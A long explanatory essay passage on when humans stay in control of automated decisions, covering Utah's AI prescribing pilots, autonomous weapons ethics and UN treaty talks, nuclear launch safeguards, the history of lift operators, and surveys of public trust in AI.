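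Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue. But the company's terms of service said it could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. According to Nonalgorithmic, researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August still reported terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration. A court might not enforce those terms, but a patient would have to spend time and money challenging them.

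### What the pilot has found so far

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the rest to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as test results, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

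Those were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the results, and in 13 renewals both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many renewals they checked.

The numbers are also small. Between January and September patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two groups of medicines could have reached it. Even 600 renewals without serious harm would show only that, with 95% confidence, such harm happens in fewer than 1 in 200 renewals.

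Doctronic has a financial reason to end the reviews soon. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, the $4 fee pays for 96 seconds of it. Patients pay the fee themselves, so the company does not need an insurer to create a billing code.

Utah has allowed a second company, Nolla Health, to let AI issue *first* prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments. A doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, doctors review prescriptions daily after the software issues them, and after that they check only a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The pilot excludes severe acne and oral medicines, and the software must choose from treatments that doctors have already approved.

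Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, had warned about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted system without the scrutiny the original got. Nolla's pilot did get its own review, but the state moved from renewals to new prescriptions in less than a year, before it had good evidence about the renewals.

### Proposals to let AI prescribe

A state can waive its own laws but not federal ones. The FDA could decide that prescribing software is a medical device that needs its permission. In January the agency said that Utah's programme was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and by July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene (Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)). The pilots therefore depend partly on the FDA's choice not to intervene, which a new commissioner could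 reverse.

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would clarify the position by letting AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA approves, clears or authorises it. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, after a similar bill he introduced in 2023 failed to pass. Modern Action lists the latest action on H.R. 238 as referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

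Even if H.R. 238 passed, each state would have to agree. Doctronic's founders have held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, so state waivers look like the more likely route in the next few years. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed licensing AI, with tests comparable to those for doctors. That would replace the rule that only people may prescribe with a standard that software could meet. A regulator could withdraw the licence of any software that stopped meeting the standard.

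### Checking another licensed profession

The same checks can be applied to other fields, such as building design. American states generally require a licensed engineer or architect to take responsibility for the plans of larger buildings and mark them with a personal seal. The first check is exactly what the law reserves for that person. If the engineer only has to seal the plans, software can do nearly all the design work while one engineer seals far more plans than before. If the engineer must personally supervise the design, software can replace fewer people. Another check is who can waive the rule, since in Utah that power lay outside the medical board.

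An insurer that covers only work reviewed by a licensed engineer can also keep the engineer in that role after the legislature has dropped the requirement. If the software company promises to pay for mistakes, its terms of service may cap its liability, as Doctronic's do, at an amount that would be of little use to the owner of a cracked building.

The payer's rule may differ again. An engineering firm has little reason to reduce an engineer's hours if the client pays by the hour, but it keeps the saving if the client pays a fixed price. A bank that lends only against sealed plans also keeps the engineer involved, whatever the client wants.

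Finally, automation is likely to come earlier to work that the rule already exempts or that professionals rarely do. The eye test reached people who were skipping their examinations, ChestLink reports only X-rays it classifies as normal, and Doctronic started with drugs a doctor had already prescribed. Many states let people build small houses without an engineer's seal, so software will probably design a house on its own long before it designs a hospital.

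## Weapons and nuclear launch: ethical and treaty limits

An autonomous weapon, once somebody activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. Some people object to such weapons however well they perform, whereas many objections to medical software would no longer apply if it treated patients better than doctors do. Armed forces already use some autonomous weapons, mostly against incoming missiles, and governments have argued for more than a decade about whether to ban or restrict the rest.

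### The objection to delegated killing

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. He thought someone should at least deliberate before taking a life. This is the dignity argument from employment law with much higher stakes, and it applies even if machines aim better than people. But an artillery crew also kills people it never sees. If that is acceptable because an officer chose the time and place, releasing an autonomous weapon over one field for ten minutes might be acceptable too when an officer makes the same choice. Heyns's argument is strongest against weapons that search large areas for a long time.

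Another objection is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagines such a weapon committing what would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmer could not predict the act, the commander could not control it, and punishing the machine is pointless. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unethical because somebody must be responsible for deaths in war. A government could hold commanders responsible for every weapon they release, but this might only put them in Elish's moral crumple zone, blamed for acts they could not control.

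Soldiers also use judgement that is hard to write down as rules. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how a girl of about five or six walked around his sniper team in Afghanistan, apparently reporting its position to the Taliban. He thinks the laws of war would have allowed the team to shoot her, but nobody suggested it. A machine that followed only the law might have fired. Programmers could forbid it to shoot children, but they would have to anticipate every case like this one.

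Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, gives the main reply in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He thinks machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, at least in narrow situations, because a robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself and does not panic or want revenge. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines in Iraq agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect.

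Nobody has shown in combat that autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, and the armies that could test this have little reason to publish bad results. But if Arkin is right that they would, requiring a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths. People who object to these weapons only because machines make mistakes should then accept them, while people who object on grounds of dignity would have to say how many additional deaths they would tolerate to uphold that principle.

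### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats have mostly expressed these concerns as a demand for meaningful human control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. The term was central to UN discussions by 2014, but governments still have not agreed on a definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective.

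The best-known attempt to make it precise is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They start from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. As Liu and Xu explain it, people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and that is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for machines:

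- **Tracking:** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who designed or used it. That person must understand what it can do, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose an officer sends a drone to destroy a tank, and the tank's crew climbs out and surrenders. If the drone can't recognise surrender, it fails the tracking condition, even if the officer approved the target. A system may fail the tracing condition if its operator approves targets without understanding how the software chose them.

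A weapon that nobody monitors could in principle satisfy both conditions. Meaningful human control, defined this way, is therefore a different requirement from having a human in the loop, and a treaty that used this definition might not require anyone to monitor the weapon.

### What the American rules require

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build systems that allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each strike. American officials have said that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgement when they decide how, when and where to use the weapon.

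An officer might limit a weapon in advance to attacking enemy radars within a 5 km square for 20 minutes. This is like setting the braking sensitivity in Baum and Laux's example of a car.

A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. It exempts some systems, including supervised ones that defend bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The deputy defence secretary can also waive a review when the military need is urgent. The directive binds only the Pentagon, which can rewrite it without asking Congress. Outsiders can't check how strict the reviews are because the Pentagon does not publish them.

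The United States still prefers national controls to a treaty. The Pentagon has set up an autonomous weapons working group, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

A separate dispute concerned which military uses AI suppliers may forbid. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When it refused to drop these limits in February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and by April two courts had disagreed on whether to suspend the Pentagon's measures while the cases continued. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order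 and said the agreement preserved human responsibility for the use of force.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough, so better models could remove that objection. A supplier's refusal also has little effect on a customer that can buy from a competitor.

### The UN votes and the 2026 talks

In October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a non-binding resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five that voted against as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The Assembly passed an earlier resolution on these weapons, also non-binding, in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed. The majority has hardly changed since then,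 but the opposition now includes the United States.

Binding rules could come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. They have not agreed on a new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

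The parties made some progress in September 2026 by agreeing on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. But the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the draft. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that they removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

That left the November review conference in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating rules. A group led by Ireland wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. On the first day Russia objected to letting observers take part, which forced much of the week's discussion behind closed doors. A later draft would have begun negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would largely restate how existing law applies to these weapons, according to Head Topics' *UN killer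 robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports from Geneva that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November, the parties instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The group doing this work may recommend a binding protocol, but the mandate does not commit anyone to adopt one.

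The Guardian called this a collapse, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The talks do continue, but each party still has a veto, so binding rules from the CCW by the end of 2028 look unlikely.

Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States and Israel, like Russia, opposed them. The positions of France and Germany are less clear. Bot Mutiny names both among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, while the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 lists them among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement in November.

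The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricting the others. This would still allow a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Three days after the conference ended, the ICRC (2026) told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put warfare "beyond the limits of human control".

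States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says governments can negotiate such a treaty in 15 months. The treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and the largest military powers probably would not join.

### When seconds decide

Before these talks began, some weapons could already fire without a person approving each shot, because incoming missiles left little time to decide. A missile skimming the sea may appear over a ship's horizon about 25 km away. At 300 metres per second it arrives in 83 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in 28. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect a missile, track it and open fire by itself. The crew decides when to turn on the automatic mode and can stop the gun, so they are on the loop. Few people object, because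 the gun is meant to destroy missiles and a crew that insists on approving each shot may lose the ship.

Human approval does not prevent mistakes under this kind of pressure. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

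The Patriot air-defence system made the opposite kind of error during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile aimed at its radar. The jet did not return the signal that would have identified it as friendly. The battery's crew had little time to decide and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

On 2 April another battery reported a ballistic missile that turned out to be an American F/A-18 fighter. According to Scharre, commanders had by then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently as a precaution, but the system was in automatic mode. It fired without further command and killed the pilot, Nathan White. On standby, the launchers could not fire until someone readied them. After the officer's order, the crew could only prevent a launch by intervening, and they had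 almost no time to do so.

A US Defense Science Board task force later found that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that real targets were rare, since Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms for nine real attacks. The task force wanted operators to be more involved, but that could not give them more time. Better identification of friendly aircraft would have helped both the operators and the software.

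### Drones and jamming

In Ukraine, the usual reason for automating drones is to keep them working when their radio link is jammed. An operator flies a small attack drone by watching its video, and enemy jamming often cuts the signal as the drone approaches its target. Many drones therefore carry software that tracks a target after the operator has chosen it and completes the attack without a signal.

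If a drone loses its link after the operator has chosen a target, a human has still made that choice, but nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. If the link fails before the operator has chosen, the drone can be designed to abandon the mission or to pick a target itself. Those two designs are very different morally, although the same camera and computer might support either.

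Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. To score three hits, an army needs 20 drones on average at a 15% hit rate, but only four at 75%. Few commanders under attack would give up that advantage to follow a rule that the enemy might ignore.

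Engineers can sometimes overcome jamming without delegating the operator's decision to the drone. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the operator can steer until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

The next change may come from the number of drones. RBC-Ukraine reports that operators increasingly assign tasks to groups of drones instead of flying each one, and that manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator while people still decide whether to strike. However, a person who receives 30 proposed targets a minute has only two seconds to review each, so they would be approving strikes in name only.

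### Nuclear launch

The decision to launch nuclear weapons seems the most likely to stay with humans. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had detected nothing, and he reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered the alarm.

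Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. He is still a good example of useful supervision, because he had some evidence that did not come from the satellites and was willing to disbelieve their warning. American officers also checked a warning against other evidence in November 1979, when a training scenario made their screens show a massive Soviet attack. They looked directly at the satellite and radar data and found no missiles. Neither case proves that people will always catch such errors, and one missed error could kill millions.

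The Soviet Union nonetheless built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", which became operational in 1985. It was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked, largely from the account of Valery Yarynich, an officer who had helped to develop it:

1. Leaders activated the system in a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions, and the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
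3. If there had been explosions and the leadership was silent, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. If they gave the order, command rockets flew over the country and transmitted launch signals to the nuclear missiles.

According to this account, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. The decision to launch therefore stayed with people, but it passed from the country's leaders to a few officers who might know almost nothing about what had happened. Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation did not have to launch at the first warning. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system was still in service. Outsiders can't verify whether it still depends on officers in a bunker.

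American policy is more public. The defence act that President Biden signed in December 2024 states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This statement of policy carries no penalty and leaves the military free to use AI elsewhere in the system. A 2022 nuclear policy review went further, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it, but a later administration can abandon that promise without a vote in Congress.

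In November 2024, U.S. President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. It does not cover Russia and provides for no inspections. Nobody outside the two militaries can confirm how their launch systems work, and neither would want to show the other.

The statement also does not specify who or what interprets a warning. A missile launched from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. If every screen and adviser relies on the same AI assessment, the president has much less independent evidence than Petrov had.

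### When an ethical limit holds

Shared interest helps explain why nuclear launch differs from drone warfare. The United States does not want its own missiles to start a war by mistake, so it has a reason to keep a person in charge even if it cannot check China's promise to do the same. By contrast, an army that keeps a person in charge of every drone strike while its enemy does not may lose more soldiers.

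Automation also offers less military advantage in nuclear launch than in ship defense, where reacting a minute sooner can save the ship. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can retaliate hours after an attack, so it gains little by automating the order. The incentive is stronger for a country that could lose all its leaders and weapons in a first strike, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared such a strike. New weapons that reached leaders faster, or sensors that could find submarines, would weaken the human role in launch more than a better AI model would.

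A ban is easier to keep when armies have little use for the weapon. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had made them a regular weapon, and soldiers had plenty of other ways to fight. Landmines are more useful, and in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. They had accepted the moral case for the ban for years, and Russia had not attacked any of them when they decided to leave.

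Human control is particularly hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs human approval to strike may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Inspectors could use logs to check who approved a strike, but only if the army kept them and let outsiders read them. Physical limits are easier to check. A treaty could restrict how long a weapon may search for targets, or ban weapons that have no receiver for a stop order, although jamming could still block the order.

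The US–China talks suggest some shared interest beyond nuclear weapons. At the November conference, the United States said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3, but it still resisted a binding treaty. A limit on weapons that seek out and attack people in cities is more likely to be accepted than a general rule, because armies would lose less by agreeing to it. When the targets are missiles, or vehicles on a heavily jammed front line, operators will probably still set limits in advance but lose the power to approve each shot.

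## Public trust and culture, from lift operators to AI

The public can keep a person at a machine without any law or treaty, by refusing to use the machine otherwise. The usual example is the lift, though the driverless lift of 1900 was not a finished machine. In the popular version, told in Henn's 2015 American public radio report *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, engineers had a driverless lift by 1900, people hated it, and they needed more than fifty years to get comfortable with it. If that were right, fear alone could hold back a finished machine for half a century, and forecasts for driverless cars or smaller cockpit crews should allow for it.

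### What the early push-button lift could not do

The architectural historian Lee Gray describes the first patents for operatorless lifts in *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series in the trade magazine Elevator World. In 1886 a Boston engineer, John Clark, applied to patent a lift that moved while somebody held down a button. In 1891 Andrew Coyle designed one that needed a single push, with a button in the car for each floor and a call button on each landing. Cyprien Mailloux, whose patents date from 1895, wrote that his system was for "unskilled persons", especially in private houses. Owners of houses and small apartment buildings were the first to install push-button lifts, according to Elevator World.

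These buildings suited them because few people wanted the lift at the same time. As Gray explains, the car answered one call at a time, and other calls had no effect until it had finished. It stopped reliably level with the floor only at fairly low speeds, and passengers had to open and close the doors themselves.

This would not work in an office. Suppose 300 people arrive within half an hour. A lift that takes one person at a time and needs a minute for each round trip carries 30 of them. A lift that collects ten people and drops them off in order might need two and a half minutes per trip, but it carries 120. The building needs ten lifts of the first kind or three of the second. For decades, running a lift the second way required an operator.

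Engineers automated the operator's skills one at a time. Automatic levelling arrived in the early 1920s. In 1925 three engineers at Otis, the largest American lift maker, applied for patents on what became "collective control", in which the car stored calls and picked up everyone travelling in its direction. Otis offered one version for passengers to run and another for an operator, whose job had shrunk to little more than pressing the buttons and working the doors.

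Owners of busy buildings usually did not choose the passenger-run version. It still had manual doors. Powered doors existed, but Gray suggests they may have been too crude to use safely without an operator. Some buildings compromised by employing an operator for the rush hours and letting passengers work the buttons themselves for the rest of the day. Owners had good reason to want more than this compromise, since a 1927 Otis paper put the cost of operators for two lifts running day and night at about $4,000 a year.

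*The Evolution of Elevators*, by the Otis engineer Nichols, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. Nichols presumably means the first in a large building, because householders had been running their own lifts for half a century. An office block in New Orleans followed within months (Southeastern Architectural Archive, 2011). Time's *Goods & Services*, covering an installation in Illinois, reported Otis's claim that its new controls made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time. The controls favoured upward trips in the morning and downward ones at quitting time, and added only 2.5% to the price.

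Even people in the industry doubted operatorless lifts. Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, thought they were "not practical" in busy office buildings, so in May 1950 he applied for a patent on an alternative. According to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*, he wanted to put a television camera and a two-way speaker in each car, so that operators at a ground-floor console could ask passengers where they were going and send the cars off. This was remote supervision much like Waymo's, except that Shirley's operators would have handled every trip.

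### The strike and the unions

On 24 September 1945, about 15,000 lift operators, doormen, porters and other building workers went on strike in New York. More than a million and a half people milled around the streets or stayed at home, and the city's economy lost an estimated $100 million, according to Freeman's *Working Class New York*. Freeman gives the loss of federal tax revenue separately, as $8 million a day, though Henn calls the $100 million "lost taxes". An arbitrator later gave the strikers favourable terms. The union's own account, 32BJ SEIU's *Our History*, says the strike ended with a ten-year peace agreement.

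Owners cut lift operators once they could buy a lift that coped with a morning rush. Henn presents the strike as the turning point, after which owners demanded driverless lifts, and it surely gave them a motive. But the United States had about 87,000 lift operators in 1940 and 97,000 in 1950, five years after the strike, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*. The number then fell to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970.

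The unions campaigned against the new lifts. Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators* records that in 1953 the leader of a Chicago union local with 4,000 members appealed directly to tenants. He said that automatic lifts would not lower anyone's rent, and that operators could have prevented robberies, assaults and even murders in apartment buildings. Rail unions have made similar arguments about safety, but they also won contracts and crew laws that lasted for decades after the equipment changed. The lift operators' bargaining power came mainly from the fact that buildings could not function without them, and they lost it as each building switched to automatic lifts.

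By November 1963 New York had 10,000 lift operators, down from 35,000 in 1950, according to a union president quoted in Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). The Empire State Building was about to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts and dismiss 65 operators. Its managers expected to recover the money within five years, or about $6,150 a year for each operator. The owner of an old metro line may wait decades to recover the cost of automating it, which helps to explain why lift operators disappeared much faster than train drivers.

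### How much of the delay was fear

Passengers were nervous about driverless lifts. Gray told Henn that people walked in, looked around and walked straight out to find the operator. In 1954 *The New Yorker* reported that owners of new buildings were installing automatic lifts and then paying operators to run them until the tenants were "brave enough" to push the buttons themselves. This is the clearest evidence that distrust alone kept operators in the job, because the owners had already paid for lifts that could run without them.

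But that delay began around 1950, and by 1963 most of New York's operators had gone. It lasted years rather than half a century, and passengers' nerves didn't cause all of it, because owners also took time to replace old lifts.

Fear may also have slowed the engineering. Gray sees the many manual controls in one of Otis's 1925 designs as a sign that its inventors were reluctant to remove the operator from large buildings. A manufacturer that expects passengers to walk out of a lift without an operator has less reason to perfect one. So nobody can say exactly how many of the fifty years were due to fear, but fear did not cause all of them.

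Manufacturers tried to calm passengers with recorded voices. According to Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, Westinghouse introduced its "Phantom Voice" in a New York office building in the summer of 1954, and Otis followed a year later. The recordings asked passengers to press a button for their floor or let go of the door. If someone pressed the red emergency button, the lift stopped and the voice explained how to restart it. Some versions also let passengers talk to an engineer through the speaker, and Henn mentions a telephone.

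The voice only gave instructions, but the button and the speaker replaced part of what the operator had done, since passengers could now stop the car and reach someone who knew how it worked. The button dated back at least to 1925, when Otis put a safety switch in its passenger-run design, but manufacturers did not make sure passengers knew what it did until the 1950s. A robotaxi company that wants to attract nervous riders can copy the stop button and the call for help fairly cheaply, without putting an employee in the car.

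Passengers then began to fear other passengers, a problem that better controls could not solve. By 1963 some young women in New York would not enter an empty lift and waited until half a dozen people had got in. The operator had also been a witness, though this was not part of driving a lift. Some buildings installed cameras and had the doorman watch the screens. Decades after passengers had stopped fearing automatic lifts, the New York transit authority met protests when it announced plans to reassign about two dozen operators at five of its deepest subway stations, according to Elevator World's *The Same as It Was*.

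### The only occupation that automation eliminated

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen examined what had become of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census by 2010. He found that only one, the lift operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. Others had disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a new technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

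Bessen's count shows that machines rarely do *every* task in an occupation. People often quote it to show that machines rarely replace workers, but it treats an occupation that lost 95% of its workers as a survivor. Automatic switching, for example, removed telephone operators from nearly every call without ending the occupation. Conversable Economist's *Telephone switchboard operators rise and fall* (2020) recounts that in 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought their decline might be almost over, because no foreseeable machine could completely handle emergency calls, credit-card calls, conference calls or long-distance calls from coin boxes. Her list was sensible, but machines took over some of these tasks, and others disappeared along with the coin boxes.

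An occupation can also grow while people leave a control loop. Bessen's best-known case is the bank teller. Cash machines took over much of the counting of money, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. Teller numbers have since fallen as customers moved to banking by phone. In both periods, nobody at the bank approved an ordinary cash withdrawal. Forecasts of whether a person will stay in a loop should therefore count tasks rather than occupations, so Bessen's figure is of little help. It also stops before the current generation of AI.

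### Which jobs Americans would give to AI

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard tried to separate doubts about whether AI works from the belief that using it is wrong. In *Performance or Principle* (2025), they asked 2,357 American adults about a sample of 940 occupations. People rated each occupation twice, once for AI as it is today and once for an imagined AI that does the job better and more cheaply than a person. They also answered questions meant to measure moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for something is wrong whatever the benefits. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises the method in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

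With today's AI, the public supported automating 30% of the occupations studied. With better and cheaper AI, this rose to 58%. Clerks, transport planners and data-entry workers were among the jobs people would accept automating once the technology was good enough. People already accepted automating cashiers and conveyor operators, although the technology was not yet ready. For clergy, childcare workers and therapists, better performance made almost no difference to public support.

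Friis and Riley put about 12% of occupations in this morally protected group. In roughly another 30%, people still did not support automation but did not find it repugnant. They might have been worried about unemployment or might not have believed in the perfect machine. This middle group is much harder to forecast than the protected one.

The protected jobs mostly involve care, emotional support or spiritual leadership. But the researchers also found strong moral resistance in some occupations that AI can already help with, including school psychologists and, more surprisingly, fraud examiners. Perhaps people dislike the idea of a machine accusing someone of a crime. Michigan's experience with MIDAS, which wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, suggests that this concern is reasonable.

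Each person rated ten occupations, so each occupation got only about 25 ratings. That is enough to find a pattern across 940 jobs but not to place any one job precisely. If half the public would automate a job, a sample of 25 could easily show 35% or 65% support. Asking the same person again about an improved machine may also have hinted at the expected answer. The questions were about replacing people in a job, so the answers don't show whether someone who would let AI do a transport planner's work would still want a planner to check it.

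In SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, Riley advises companies to find out, before they automate, where the public most values a "personal touch". That advice is reasonable for a business whose customers can leave, but less useful for predicting what will happen to work that customers never see.

### What workers want, task by task

Workers' support for automation varies by task and occupation. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks that they do themselves. Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, mainly to free up time for more valuable work. Those in arts, design and media were much less keen.

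Shao's team also asked how much human involvement each task should have, on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 1 the AI does the task alone, at level 3 the person and the AI are equal partners, and at level 5 the AI can't work without the person's continuous involvement. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

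Wanting to keep their jobs gives workers a reason to answer this way, but when they explained their worries, they mentioned distrust of the AI's accuracy and reliability about twice as often as losing their jobs. They may also know about parts of the task that the experts overlooked, as the doorman in 1963 knew who didn't belong in the lift. The tasks on which workers and experts disagree are a good place to look for work that a machine would leave undone.

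Workers' preferences also differ from what improves the result. Equal partnership with AI appeals to them, but in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. If employers find the same in their own offices, their main reason to pay for such a partnership will be staff satisfaction.

### Are human judges fairer?

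The strongest claims for a human decision concern courts, where even an accurate machine might seem to deny people their day before a judge. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested this in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) by giving members of the public descriptions of legal proceedings. The descriptions differed in whether a human or an AI decided the case, whether the person had a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to understand.

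People rated the human judge as fairer than the AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret, and an AI judge with both features could seem as fair as a human judge without them. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than doubts about whether the judge had listened to or understood the person.

If that is right, much of the seemingly moral objection to AI judges is really doubt about their competence, and it could fade as machines improved. The legal right to a human decision would then lose some of its popular support. But the participants were reading about someone else's case. A defendant just sentenced to five years in prison may care much more about who imposed the sentence, and Friis and Riley's results suggest that some people would object however well the machine performed.

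### Trust by country, and in the air

Surveys of AI in general show less trust than surveys of particular jobs. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Trust was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%).

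The Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries in spring 2025. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 16% were more excited than concerned. Half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with about one in six South Koreans. Both countries are rich and use technology widely, so neither wealth nor exposure to technology can explain the difference alone.

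A company could therefore remove people sooner in one country than in another, even with identical machines. But these questions are too general to show in which countries, since someone who is anxious about AI because of fake videos may be content for it to drive a train.

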